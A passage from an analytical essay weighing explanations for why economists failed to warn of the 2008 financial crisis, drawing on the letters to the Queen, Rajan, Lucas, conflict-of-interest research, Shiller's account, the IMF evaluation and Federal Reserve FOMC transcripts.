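The economist Tom Palley replied to the first letter a week after its date, in *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009). He blamed "the sociology of the economics profession", in which people had to accept the dominant view "or face exclusion". Of all the verdicts, his comes closest to describing reputational herding. But a profession can exclude people without silencing anyone. If leading departments hire only people who already accept the dominant view, their staff will sincerely hold it, and dissenters will keep dissenting at less prestigious institutions. Palley's evidence fits this pattern. He cited three articles from 2006 that had predicted trouble, one in the magazine *Mother Jones* and two from the Levy Institute, where Godley worked.

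In August 2009, Geoffrey Hodgson of the University of Hertfordshire and nine colleagues sent the Queen a letter of their own. They complained that Besley and Hennessy had not admitted any fault in how economists are trained. Students learned mathematical techniques, they wrote, but typically no psychology, philosophy or economic history. They quoted an American Economic Association commission, which had worried in 1991 that graduate programmes were producing "idiot savants skilled in technique but innocent of real economic issues". They also wanted people to take more notice of warnings expressed without numbers, as Rajan's largely was.

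If training was the cause, economists with a broader education should have done better before 2008. The letter does not make that comparison, though it would be useful.

Colander, Föllmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics*, were more specific about what economists could not see. Many models of the whole economy treated all households as a single "representative" person who correctly understood how the economy works. One person cannot refuse to lend to himself, so such a model cannot represent a panic in which banks stop lending to one another, and an economist could use it honestly and see no danger.

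Banks' risk models had a related weakness, because each user assumed that everyone else would behave as before. In October 1987 many investors had automatic programs that sold shares when prices fell. A small fall triggered them all, and American share prices dropped by about 20 percent in a day.

Colander and colleagues did accuse the financial economists who built these models of keeping quiet. They argued that these economists knew how unrealistic the assumptions were but gave the public little warning while banks built a financial system on the models. They thought it almost inconceivable that such bright people had not understood the problem, and more likely that the modellers did not see warning the public as their job. If so, the modellers kept quiet out of indifference rather than fear.

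There is little evidence for this. Colander and colleagues infer what the modellers knew from how clever they were, and quote none of them admitting it. The nearest thing to an example is research from 2005 and 2006 on securities backed by packages of loans. It mentioned that these securities might increase systemic risk, but concluded that this was a matter for governments, not banks. A modeller could also know that a model's assumptions were false without knowing that the banks were in danger.

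Rajan disagreed about the models. *Why the experts failed to foresee the crisis*, his February 2011 column in The National, pointed out that economists had plenty of models of cash shortages, reckless bankers and irrational investors. He also doubted that faith in free markets was to blame. As a group, behavioural economists, who think the idea of efficient markets is a joke, had not predicted the crisis, and nor had left-leaning economists who distrust markets. This is a good test of that explanation, although Baker and Keen, who both had little faith in financial markets, did see part of the danger.

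The blogger Noah Smith replied the next day in Noahpinion's *The Wrongness of Raghuram Rajan* (2011). He agreed that the models existed but said that prominent advisers did not use them. Ben Bernanke had made his name with a model of how debt crises spread to the rest of the economy, yet as chairman of the Federal Reserve he had not used it to argue for limits on banks' borrowing. Smith thought that economists have no good way to choose between models, so advisers follow their instincts and pick ones that "don't rock the boat". Concern for reputation could well affect that choice, and an adviser who picked the comfortable model for that reason might later forget that there had been a choice.

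### Lucas's defence

Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, thought the critics were asking for something impossible. *In defence of the dismal science* (Lucas, 2009) relies on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that a financial asset's price reflects all relevant, generally available information. If an economist published a formula that reliably predicted crashes a week ahead, investors would sell immediately, the crash would come a week early, and the formula would stop working.

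Kay, a British economist, summed up Lucas's argument as a theory which predicts that crises cannot be predicted, and advised a wise sovereign to "seek counsel elsewhere". The argument is reasonable about the timing of a crisis, but an economist in 2006 could still have reported that the investment banks relied on overnight loans.

Lucas also defended reassuring simulations that Frederic Mishkin, a Federal Reserve governor, had presented in the summer of 2007. He wrote that they showed what would happen if there was no crisis, and that both Mishkin and Bernanke had recognised there might be one. He compared taking drastic action in advance to swerving off the road in case an oncoming driver swerved into your lane.

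Lucas seems to have missed a problem with this defence. If the two officials did think a crisis was possible, people who heard only the simulations were told less than the officials knew. But Lucas gives no evidence of what either man believed, and the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's closed meetings are a better source.

### Money from finance

The documentary *Inside Job* popularized a less flattering explanation, that banks had been paying the economists. One of its examples was Lawrence Summers, who had called Rajan's premise "largely misguided" in 2005. According to the film, he earned more than $20 million from the financial industry between 2001 and 2008. Summers later told two researchers that he had disclosed these connections.

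In *Dangerous interconnectedness* (2012), Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein of the University of Massachusetts studied 19 prominent academic economists who belonged to two groups proposing financial reforms after the crisis. They searched CVs and media archives for the economists' paid or official roles at financial firms, then checked whether the economists had mentioned these roles in their writing and public appearances from 2005 to 2009.

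Fifteen of the 19 economists had ties to private financial firms, as founders, directors or consultants. Of these 15, 13 never mentioned the ties in the academic papers the researchers checked. Eleven had also written for the media, given interviews or testified, and eight of those never mentioned the ties there. They may have had more ties, because consultancies are hard to find unless somebody lists them.

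These figures show that conflicts of interest were common in this group and rarely disclosed, but not that the money changed anybody's opinion. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein say that their sample is far too small to settle that. They chose 19 leading economists, not a random sample, and measured their opinions about reforms after the crisis. They scored each economist out of 100 for support for regulation, counting the proposals of the economist's group as well. Their published scores average about 29 for the fifteen economists with ties and 30 for the four without. That is almost no difference, but most of the 19 had signed one of two joint proposals, which would have hidden any difference.

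The grounds for suspicion are stronger in medicine, where many studies have found that drug research tends to favour the company that paid for it. But Rajan argued in his column that many economists had few ties to business and had been no better than the others at seeing the crisis coming. Smith answered that no economist is really independent of finance, because banks hire so many economists that they push up professors' pay everywhere. In Smith's view, a professor who wants a smaller financial industry is therefore arguing for a pay cut. But the effect on any one professor must be tiny, and it would apply equally to the economists who did give warnings.

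A proper test would compare how many financial economists with and without industry ties gave warnings, using two groups that were otherwise similar in 2005. Even if those with ties gave fewer warnings, the reason might be that they had sincerely come to share their clients' opinions. The lack of disclosure may have continued after the scandal. Conlow (2024), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking*, writes that, unlike medicine and law, economics still has no rules that forbid conflicts of interest or require economists to disclose them.

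### Not looking

Rajan himself thought that "many simply were not paying attention". Macroeconomists typically do not follow research on finance or property, and seeing the crisis coming required knowledge of all three fields. Few economists try to learn all three, because the profession rewards careful work on narrow questions. Forecasting is even less attractive, because forecasts are often wrong and a wrong one damages the forecaster's reputation. Many academics therefore avoid current events altogether.

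In reputational herding, an economist finds something alarming and does not say it. Rajan's economist never looks, partly because she can see in advance that she would gain little from knowing. Extending the example of Ann and Ben shows how herding leads to not looking. Ben says "calm" whatever his evidence shows. Suppose he does not have the evidence yet, and collecting it would take six months. Since it would not change what he says, he would do better to spend the time on something else. If he realises this at the start, he will not collect the evidence, and so will never find the cause for doubt that he would have kept to himself.

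Reputation would then have caused the silence without leaving any trace in Ben's private papers. He would give the same calm answer in an anonymous survey and would have no reason to sell his bank shares. The lack of a gap between private and public views therefore does not prove that reputation had no effect, since it may have influenced people earlier, when they were choosing what to study.

Promising such people anonymity would achieve nothing, but somebody could ask them to look, which is roughly what happened to Rajan when he had to write a paper for Jackson Hole.

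Other economists have described similar pressures. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that the profession rewards "hard" research, so economists neglect important subjects that are difficult to study that way. Ten years after the crisis, he blamed journals for making it very difficult for economists to write about anything outside their own subfield, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's retrospective *Why Economists Failed to Predict the Financial Crisis*. Oxford professor Ian Goldin said it was "career suicide" for junior academics to depart from what the journals want, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Why Economists Won't Help Fix the Economy*.

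Besides these opinions, there is some data on what economists were studying. In *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022) analysed 14,270 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading economists, published between 1999 and 2016. They counted a paper as about crises if the word appeared in its first five paragraphs. The share of such papers fell from 10 percent in 1999 to 6 or 7 percent just before the crisis, then rose to almost 18 percent in 2011.

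The differences between fields are more striking. A summary of the research on the website VoxEU reports that in 2007 only one of 92 papers on asset pricing mentioned a crisis, and only four of 86 on corporate finance. Economists who worked on international finance had used the word in almost 30 percent of their papers since 1999, but they were mostly studying poorer countries that foreign investors had suddenly abandoned. The researchers also used software to sort the papers into 500 topics. One topic, made up of securitization and "repo" (a kind of short-term loan on which investment banks relied), ranked 423rd in 2008 and 40th a year later. As Rajan had said, crises were a subject for economists who looked abroad, not for those who studied American finance.

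A count of published papers cannot show why papers on a topic are missing. An economist who studied securitization but was afraid to publish would leave the same gap as one who never studied it. But a paper that only described how repo worked would hardly have made its author look alarmist, so lack of interest seems the more likely reason.

It is less clear that reputation caused the lack of interest. Many of the NBER's economists are senior and edit the leading journals themselves, so they had little to fear from writing about an unusual subject. They may have kept up habits they formed when they were junior, or they may have found other subjects more interesting. Division of labour is also sensible in most years. To show that career concerns steered economists away, one would want evidence that they considered the subject and dropped it for fear of not getting published, or that those with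 tenure took it up more often.

### Telling the verdicts apart

Several of these explanations could be true together, but each would leave different evidence behind.

| Explanation | Private doubts before 2008 | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody watched the whole system (Besley and Hennessy) | About separate parts | Files in which each institution noted its own piece and nobody combined them |
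| Narrow training (Hodgson) | Few | More warnings from economists with a broader education |
| Models that left out crises (Colander and colleagues) | About the models | Better warnings from models that include debt and bank lending |
| Nobody can forecast a crash (Lucas) | Possible, but without a date | Failure of every forecasting method on later crashes |
| Money from finance (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein) | Few, or hidden for pay | Fewer warnings from economists with ties than from similar ones without |
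| Not paying attention (Rajan) | Almost none | Little research on the subject, and private papers as calm as public ones |
| Reputational herding | Widespread | Private papers more worried than public ones, with no other reason for the difference |

The research on NBER papers supports Rajan's explanation, and the government papers in the second letter to the Queen support Besley and Hennessy's. Bezemer's finding that successful forecasters watched debt gives some support to Colander and colleagues. The evidence for the other explanations is weaker.

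Nearly everyone who offered a verdict also had an interest in it. If nobody was responsible for the whole system, no official at the Academy's forum had personally failed. Lucas was defending theories he had helped to build. Colander and colleagues recommended statistical methods that some of them had developed. Hodgson edited a journal of institutional economics, and his *The Great Crash of 2008 and the Reform of Economics* (Hodgson 2009), dated a month before the Academy's letter, asked whether the crash was a good opportunity to reform the subject. Epstein helped to run a group of economists who wanted strict regulation, and he and Carrick-Hagenbarth used that group, which scored 92 out of 100 on their scale, as their comparison. Even Rajan, who blamed the shortage of economists able to work across several fields, was one of the few who could.

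A witness with a stake in the matter can still be right, and admissions that hurt the person making them deserve more weight. At the second forum, Macpherson gave what the British Academy called a "frank" critique, on the record, of failures by the authorities, which included his own Treasury.

None of these documents contains a comparable admission of silence, which is unsurprising. Economists who said they saw the crisis coming and kept quiet would be admitting, publicly and under their own names, to something worse than failing to foresee it, a mistake nearly everyone made. Confidential interviews, such as those the IMF's evaluators held with its staff, are more likely to bring out such an admission.

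## Testimony of self-censorship at the IMF and the New York Fed

Economists rarely admit under their own names that they held back a warning. Robert Shiller of Yale, one of the twelve successful forecasters on Bezemer's list, came close after Lehman failed. In *Challenging the Crowd in Whispers, Not Shouts*, a column for *The New York Times*, Shiller (2008) recalled speaking timidly to people who could have acted on his fears. IMF staff later made similar admissions to the IMF's evaluators, who quoted them anonymously.

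### Shiller's account

From 1990 to 2004 Shiller sat on a panel that advises the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who is also vice chairman of the committee that sets US interest rates. He told the panel he thought bubbles were developing in shares and houses, but he did so "very gently, and felt vulnerable expressing such quirky views". He believed that a member who strayed too far from the consensus risked being excluded from the group and losing the seat.

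In 2005, the year after he left, Shiller was much blunter in print. He wrote in the second edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance* that further rises in house and share prices could lead to even larger falls. Personal bankruptcies might then cause "a secondary string of bankruptcies of financial institutions" and perhaps a worldwide recession. This warning was unusually complete because it included the banks, which most early warnings left out, although he hedged each step with "could" or "might". While writing it, he feared people would accuse him of "gratuitous alarmism", and some did. The head of Toll Brothers, a large home builder, told a journalist that Shiller was "selling himself", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *They Called Him "Mr. Bubble"*.

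The theory of reputational herding predicts more candour behind closed doors, yet Shiller was more guarded in a closed meeting than in writing for the public. A closed meeting protects a speaker from the public but not from colleagues at the table. Shiller was probably worried about his colleagues' opinion of him, whereas his readers had no power to remove him from a position. Minutes of closed meetings may therefore be a poor guide to what participants privately thought. Another possible explanation is that Shiller had become more worried by 2005, because house prices had kept rising.

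His fear may have been exaggerated. The panel kept him for fourteen years, including several after he argued in the first edition of his book that shares were overpriced. He left when Timothy Geithner became president of the New York Fed, and he does not claim that his opinions were the reason. He was also a tenured professor, and a junior economist would presumably have felt more pressure to be gentle than he did.

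Shiller also reported that, in casual conversation, many of his friends among mainstream economists said they too had noticed the contagious excitement that drives bubbles, but that "very few will talk about it professionally". This is the kind of evidence that would support the herding theory, but his friends could have noticed that investors were excited without expecting banks to fail. Shiller was also unsure why they kept quiet. He thought that economists avoid psychology because they have no training in it, and that they considered bubbles an undignified subject.

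In a 2012 interview, Shiller said that mentioning bubbles at the New York Fed had felt like "bringing up astrology at an astronomer's convention", according to Central Banking's *Economics Nobel goes to CBP board member Robert Shiller*. He suggested that members of the Fed's interest rate committee might all have doubts that they could not express in a suitably professional way, so each kept quiet and together they created "an illusion of consensus". That would be pluralistic ignorance, but Shiller had never sat on the committee and was guessing.

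In March 2008, before the panic, Shiller (2008) had explained the failure differently in *How a Bubble Stayed Under the Radar*. He said most experts "didn't recognize the bubble" because of information cascades, as the housing blog Calculated Risk (2008) noted at the time in *Shiller*. People in a cascade aren't concealing what they believe. The two explanations could be true of different economists, but by November, when he wrote about self-censorship, people were looking for someone to blame.

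Some of his evidence is about people who did speak up. In 2005 he urged two agencies that regulate American banks to make mortgage lenders check that their loans suited the borrowers. He recalls that some of the agencies' own staff had raised the same concern, and that officials knew there might be a bubble but didn't take him or the staff seriously.

### How the IMF investigated itself

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from the IMF's managers and Board, examined the institution's performance from 2004 to 2007. The office says its evaluators read internal and published documents covering about forty economies and held interviews, focus groups and workshops with staff, managers, Board members and officials from member countries.

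The evaluators discarded unusual opinions unless other evidence supported them, and they say that the remarks they quote reflect widely shared views. But they do not say how many people they interviewed, so it is unclear how many they mean by "several senior staff members". They also deliberately judged the IMF with hindsight, to learn from its mistakes.

Shiller and the evaluators both blamed "groupthink", but Shiller used the word for experts who suppress their doubts, while the evaluators used it in Janis's usual sense, which would leave a group's members with few doubts to suppress. The evaluators found both groupthink and self-censorship, and reported them separately.

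### Fear for one's career

Senior staff told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", so opinions tended to "gravitate toward the middle". The office also reported that staff saw nobody suffer for a conventional assessment, even one that proved wrong.

This closely resembles the incentive in the example of Ann and Ben, where being wrong alone hurt Ben's reputation far more than being wrong along with Ann. But Ben feared looking incompetent, whereas many IMF economists feared annoying their superiors. A manager who dislikes dissent may punish even a dissenter he considers brilliant, so self-censorship from fear of annoying a superior is not reputational herding. The interviews do not show how much of each there was.

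Many staff thought that short tenures among senior people made conformity worse. Banerji calculates that the average tenure of the IMF's top managers and its two chief advisers on economics and finance fell from six and a half years in the 1990s to about two years between 2001 and mid-2008. A boss who stays for two years has little time to learn which economists are usually right, so one eccentric report could do an economist a lot of harm.

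In October 2009, one of the IMF's area departments, which handle relations with member countries, surveyed its staff, and the Independent Evaluation Office published the results. Just under half of the economists agreed that "your ideas and opinions are considered and listened to". Fewer than a third thought that the rest of the IMF listened to their department when preparing policy papers and its main reports. Almost half blamed this on incentives, such as getting little credit for good comments. One respondent complained of "no courage to take on countries, especially G7".

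These numbers call for some caution. The countries the department covered were among those the crisis hit hardest, and its staff answered a year after Lehman failed, when they had good reason to be angry with their managers. Without an earlier survey, or one from a similar organisation, it is hard to say whether "just under half" is unusually low. And an economist who complains that nobody listens to her ideas has presumably voiced them. The survey is therefore at least as good evidence that the IMF ignored its staff as that it silenced them.

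### Fear of governments

The IMF belongs to its member governments, and the richest have the most votes. Some staff said they could not speak frankly to the largest members because "you're owned by these governments". They expected their managers to side with a government in any dispute. Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace the head of the team assigned to their country, but staff throughout the organisation knew it happened.

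Some large rich countries openly pressed IMF staff to soften criticism. One economist described the final meetings with officials as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Staff who worked on the United States reported no such pressure, yet they still held back. *Bilateral Surveillance of the United States* (Dhar 2010), a background paper for the evaluation, reports that some thought criticizing the US authorities would damage their careers. Department heads sometimes toned down their economists' comments on the annual report about the United States to avoid challenging the influential team that wrote it.

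Managers gave a different reason for restraint. When Banerji asked, they replied that if the IMF could not change what happened in the United States, "why go against the Fed or the Treasury?" Their restraint came more from resignation than fear, and it may have been a sensible use of limited staff.

The IMF's treatment of different countries helps to distinguish fear of colleagues from fear of governments. The unit that covered both Britain and Ireland warned Ireland that its financial system was exposed to an overheated property market. For Britain, the unit's economists discussed how falling house prices would affect consumer spending, but not how they would affect the banks. IMF staff also told Switzerland that its two largest banks had borrowed heavily. If economists had mainly feared looking foolish to one another, they should have been as timid about Ireland and Switzerland as about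 Britain.

Some of the IMF staff's deference to powerful governments may have been sincere, however. Such governments tend to have impressive economists, and staff were sometimes in awe of the big central banks, which had better data and many more people. The Irish warnings were also weak, and an IMF assessment in mid-2006 still called the outlook for Ireland's financial system positive.

Fear of governments also affected what the IMF chose to study. In 2001 it began a regular exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. In 2003–04 some senior staff and Board members suggested adding rich countries, but the IMF left them out. Some senior staff later told the Independent Evaluation Office that it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list. In 2009 the IMF designed a version for rich countries and tested it on data available in 2006. The test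 rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as being at high risk. The designers already knew what had happened, which makes the method look better than it was, but staff in 2006 had no such exercise to warn them about rich countries.

Biagio Bossone, who wrote the evaluation's paper on Switzerland, placed more emphasis on American power in a column for VoxEU. He pointed out that the United States had refused the IMF's repeated requests to assess its financial system. He also argued that American influence worked largely by persuading IMF economists to share the American confidence in finance. If he is right, American power mostly shaped what staff believed, so they would have had fewer doubts to censor.

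### Signs that staff believed what they wrote

Much of the evidence suggests that IMF staff sincerely thought the big financial markets were sound. They praised American and British banking and encouraged other countries to copy it. They told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more and observed that Canada's cautious banks earned less than American ones. An economist who secretly feared for American banks could have said little about them instead of recommending them as a model.

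Internal guidance was equally optimistic. In February 2007 a task force on improving the IMF's financial analysis chose the 2006 report on the United States as an example of best practice. It also praised work that had found Iceland's financial system "relatively robust", but the country's three largest banks collapsed in 2008.

The Board also held strictly confidential sessions on the world economy, where staff could have expressed fears they kept from the public. The evaluators found that these discussions largely matched the public message. In March 2007, staff told the Board that recent market turbulence did not call for "a fundamental reassessment of the global outlook". In July, weeks before banks became reluctant to lend to one another, staff raised their growth forecast.

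This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that staff were hiding a widespread fear of a crash. The Board's 24 directors represent the member governments, so staff were speaking in front of the people they were afraid of offending, as Shiller was with his fellow panellists. According to Banerji, the sessions had also become previews of the next publications. Internal papers are better evidence, and Dhar found that those on the American economy were consistent with the published reports.

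In at least one case, what IMF economists published differed modestly from what they believed. The economists who wrote the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecast, were gloomier about American house prices than the team that covered the United States. They did not contradict that team's numbers and expressed their pessimism only through nuances in the text. "Pointing out risks was our way of worrying", a senior staff member told Banerji. A government reading the headline forecast would probably not have realised that they were worried.

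The IMF's private and public assessments differed much more once the crisis had begun. On 17 March 2008, just after the collapse of Bear Stearns, the IMF's financial experts wrote in an unpublished analysis that Lehman Brothers would be the firm most affected, and that under certain conditions the chance of the whole system defaulting was "more than 20 percent". In May the IMF's managers said publicly that the worst news was over. The analysis is firmer evidence than an interview because it was written at the time. But the managers may have changed their minds after the Federal Reserve intervened, since staff also told the Board in confidence that July that the risk of a financial disaster had eased. The managers also had reason to fear starting a panic. The analysis came too late to show that anyone had hidden such fears before August 2007.

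### Objections that went nowhere

Some people inside the IMF did object strongly. In spring 2005 a Board member said the favourable assessment "merely describes the calm before the storm". That autumn one department warned that the most damaging bubbles are those that last long enough for nearly everyone to believe in a new paradigm.

The best-documented dispute concerned the spring 2006 edition of the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which argued that banks were making the financial system more resilient by passing on their credit risk. The managers and most staff reviewers were unconvinced. Ten of the 24 directors, with 37 percent of the votes, thought the conclusions too optimistic, and five more, with another 18 percent, accepted them with reservations. Yet Banerji found that the idea became accepted wisdom within the institution.

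These critics spoke up, but their objections disappeared, partly because the IMF asked for comments late, when the authors had made up their minds and had time to correct only serious errors. One staff member described learning "how to get past the naysayers". The summaries of Board meetings, which emphasise agreement, left out more objections. In July 2006 one director worried about the surge in American mortgages that combined variable interest rates with little or no down payment, and another thought foreign investors were running a growing risk of losses in the United States. Dhar notes that the official summary highlighted neither concern.

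Different departments also looked at different parts of the problem. One department criticised the financial stability report for underplaying risks, but then did not examine those risks in its own work on large countries. This fits Besley and Hennessy's explanation that nobody put the parts together, and resembles what happened to Rajan's warning.

In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts came close to describing the crisis in a background paper for talks on trade imbalances. They wrote that banks in several countries held securities backed by American mortgages. They warned that trouble could spread from one institution to another because nobody knew where the risks had ended up. The IMF did not follow up on the paper.

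### The staff's reply

IMF staff replied to the evaluation in January 2011, in a response published by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and thought the evaluators should have asked whether staff had considered contrary opinions. They thought staff arguably had, but had wrongly found the much larger body of mainstream evidence more convincing. They also said that staff had mentioned many of the dangers in reports on Britain and the United States but had misjudged how much those dangers mattered to the whole system.

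IMF staff doubted that a more varied workforce would have done better, since most financial experts from many backgrounds had also missed the crisis. They noted that the successful forecasters in the evaluation were a rather uniform group of macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. They also blamed missing data about banks' hidden risks. The evaluators replied that in April 2008 the IMF had estimated, without access to any new data, that financial losses could reach $1 trillion.

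The reply is a reasonable defence against the charge of groupthink, but it hardly addresses the interviews in which staff said they feared for their careers. Staff accepted the recommendation to strengthen incentives to speak frankly but did not say how far fear had affected the warnings before 2008.

### How far to trust the testimony

Most of this testimony dates from after the crash, when having had doubts made an economist look better. People can also sincerely misremember what they thought. Suppose 10 of 100 economists had serious doubts in 2006 and all 10 remember them. If a third of the other 90 now sincerely believe they were worried too, 40 will report having had doubts, but only 10 will be right.

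Shiller's account is more credible than most because his book shows that he was worried in 2005, and because it was unflattering to admit that he had been timid in front of the New York Fed. No similar record confirms his friends' private remarks or how gently he spoke to the panel.

The IMF's interviews have a different weakness. Anonymity made it easier for staff to admit they had kept quiet, but blaming the IMF's culture also gave them an excuse for missing the crisis. Their quoted complaints are about incentives in general, and the main report quotes nobody who says he foresaw a banking collapse and withheld a warning.

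However, complaints about the IMF's culture began long before 2008, so the early ones could not have been excuses for missing the crisis. In 1995, after a financial crisis in Mexico, an internal review found that the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks. In 1999, outside evaluators urged managers to support staff who gave frank advice and recommended hiring more people with outside experience to counter conformity. These findings make it likely that fear restrained IMF economists in 2004–07, but they do not show that those economists would otherwise have warned of the crisis.

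The IMF evidence strongly supports the claim that staff were under pressure to conform, but gives little sign that they privately foresaw the crisis. Fear probably made them soften what they wrote about house prices and American policy, and discouraged them from looking further. Most seem to have believed what they said about the soundness of the big banks.

### What the IMF changed

By the time the evaluation appeared, the IMF had begun including rich countries in its search for vulnerable economies and had created a separate early-warning exercise. It had also made financial stability assessments compulsory for the 25 most important financial centres. These reforms require staff to look for danger, which helps more when staff are unaware of a risk than when they are afraid to report it.

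To encourage dissent, the evaluators recommended inviting outside critics to Board discussions and recording minority opinions in the summaries. They wanted managers to support well-founded analysis even when a government disagreed with it, and to ask staff regularly whether they felt able to challenge official views. The managing director broadly endorsed these ideas and suggested letting dissenting outside experts comment on the IMF's reports. Board members also agreed in general, but a number of them opposed a new unit to study unlikely disasters and warned that more emphasis on risks could lead to more false alarms. Staff promised to be frank with governments at least in private when a public warning might frighten the markets, so even after the reforms the IMF might have concerns that it did not make public.

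The IMF reviewed its progress that August in its *2011 Triennial Surveillance Review*, for which it commissioned studies from outside observers and had an external advisory group assess the recommendations. The review found that the crisis had led to important changes in the IMF's analysis, and that officials in member countries considered its advice timely and responsive.

Officials' approval is weak evidence that staff had become more willing to disagree with them. Most officials who spoke to the earlier evaluators had also praised the IMF's economists, and usually found them candid, even though the economists had failed to warn them. Complaints from governments may be a better sign of frankness. When the IMF published its $1 trillion estimate in 2008, senior officials in some rich countries called it alarmist.

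## What Federal Reserve officials said behind closed doors

Most of the IMF staff's testimony dates from after the crash, but the Federal Reserve has a record from before it. Its interest-rate committee, the FOMC, meets eight times a year. The Fed publishes a word-for-word transcript of each meeting about five years later, so officials speaking in 2005 did not have to worry that their remarks would frighten the markets the next morning. If senior officials were hiding alarm from the public, some of it should appear in these transcripts.

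Fed officials were well placed to see the danger. The committee brings together the Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, and they could draw on about 500 economists and 2,500 staff who supervised banks. Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) read the transcripts and other Fed papers for *What Were They Thinking?* and concluded that officials were aware of the risky new mortgages and securities but largely ignored them.

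### How rarely the subject came up

Golub and colleagues used software to count words in every transcript from 2003 to 2007. Members usually used inflation-related words hundreds of times in a meeting, and growth-related words nearly as often. Before 2007 they rarely mentioned subprime mortgages. They also rarely mentioned collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage slices of mortgage securities into new securities, or credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a default. Yet the value of new CDOs issued worldwide each year rose almost eightfold from 2003 to 2006. In a summary for VoxEU, the three researchers add that mentions of both instruments jumped in 2007, when trouble started, and fell again in 2008 as the committee turned to containing the damage.

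The committee had already seen a similar danger. In September 1998 the Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences. Greenspan called the list of banks that had failed to notice the fund's size "just mind boggling". Laurence Meyer, a governor, complained of calls from "reporters who knew more about LTCM than I did" and wanted the committee to study the episode. After one more conference call, members mentioned LTCM only twice in the next eight years, both times in passing. Everyone in finance knew about the rescue, so bringing it up took no courage. Members most likely didn't bring it up because they had stopped thinking about it.

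A word count is limited evidence, though. The committee's main job is to set interest rates, so inflation will always dominate its meetings, and members might avoid a subject out of fear or lack of interest. Their comments on housing are more informative.

### The housing meeting of June 2005

The longest discussion of housing before the crisis took place in June 2005, two months before Rajan spoke at Jackson Hole. Five staff members gave presentations, and they disagreed. Joshua Gallin said houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent. Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought "solid fundamentals" could explain the prices. Andreas Lehnert said rising house prices had supported the quality of mortgage lending by giving owners more equity in their homes. He was right, but that support would disappear if prices fell.

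Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed told the committee that bubbles could lead to a "broad financial crisis and credit crunch". His colleague John Williams countered with simulations from the Fed's main economic model. In that model, house prices affected the economy mainly through consumers, who spend less when their homes lose value. The model left out the possibility of banks no longer lending to one another, so it could not have shown the danger Rudebusch had mentioned.

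Committee members were divided too. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that property values were too low. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed reported that his supervisors saw parts of Florida as "an accident waiting to happen". Mark Olson, a Fed governor, wondered whether investors in mortgage securities would be the last to recognise the risks they were taking.

Susan Bies, another governor, asked the most searching questions. She pointed out that adjustable-rate mortgages had risen from 16 to 50 percent of new loans in a year. Private firms were now packaging unusual loans into securities, and she asked where market discipline would come from if lenders could sell the loans on. She admitted that the Fed had not "done a sterling job" on some of the riskier practices. But by the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record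 profits and "a huge cushion" of capital. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed found the staff's information "comforting". Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed called it reassuring, though she later wondered about the newer, untested credit instruments.

Several members at this meeting raised the right worries in front of Greenspan, so they do not seem to have been hiding their fears, but the committee as a whole stayed optimistic. Bies may have given way to the prevailing mood rather than to the arguments, since she returned to the subject later. She also voiced her concern publicly, warning in a 2005 speech that some banks had grown so large that they could endanger the whole system.

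What two of the staff said can also be compared with their published work. Gallin's paper on house prices and rents, first drafted in 2004, gave several reasons not to call the boom a bubble. In private he went slightly further and was willing to suggest a figure. If houses were 20 percent too expensive, prices would have to fall by about 17 percent to return to normal, roughly half the fall that followed. The gap was reversed for Lehnert, who was one of the more reassuring speakers at the meeting but later helped to write a paper showing that rents were at a record low compared with house prices.

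By December 2006, when the committee again discussed housing at length, Ben Bernanke had replaced Greenspan as chairman and house prices had stopped rising. Bies said that many of the mortgages in private securities carried "much more risk than investors have been focusing on". Sandra Pianalto of the Cleveland Fed had become more worried that the slump would make consumers cut their spending. Others described a "bi-modal" economy, in which housing and car making were weak and everything else was healthy. Bernanke noted that the weak part was about 15 percent of the economy. At that size, even a 10 percent fall in its output would reduce GDP by only 1.5 percent. This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for the effect on the banks that had financed the houses.

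Golub and colleagues found no increase in discussion of mortgage finance between Greenspan's departure and the start of the crisis in 2007, even though Bernanke's colleagues regarded him as a more inclusive leader than Greenspan. This is fairly good evidence that deference to Greenspan was not the main reason members had kept quiet.

### Why the worries did not last

Golub and colleagues looked for signs that officials had favoured banks for personal gain and found none, though they acknowledge that public documents would be unlikely to contain any. They also do not think that FOMC members were simply following textbook theory. Nobody at an FOMC meeting between 1996 and 2007 mentioned the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea behind Lucas's defence of economists.

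They put more weight on the Fed's confidence that it could clean up after a bubble. Greenspan and Bernanke both thought bubbles were hard to identify and that bursting one early might do more harm than good. After share prices collapsed in 2001, the Fed cut interest rates and the recession was mild. Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis praised this strategy of "mopping up after bubbles" at the same symposium where Rajan gave his warning. Golub and colleagues call this confidence "post hoc interventionism". An official who shared it could think a housing crash quite likely and still feel calm. But the losses of 2001 had fallen mostly on shareholders, whereas many holders of mortgage securities in 2007 had bought them with borrowed money.

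Committee members took turns speaking for about five minutes each, so a worry rarely got a reply. In September 2005 Bies asked about the new private markets in mortgage securities. Greenspan spoke next and said, "shall we break for coffee?" Members also relied on the Greenbook, the staff's economic forecast, which Meyer jokingly called an extra member of the committee. More than 60 percent of their references to it in 2005–07 were supportive. Three of the 51 pages in the main part of the January 2006 edition covered finance. In September 2007, with money markets already in trouble, the research director admitted that much of what had happened "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

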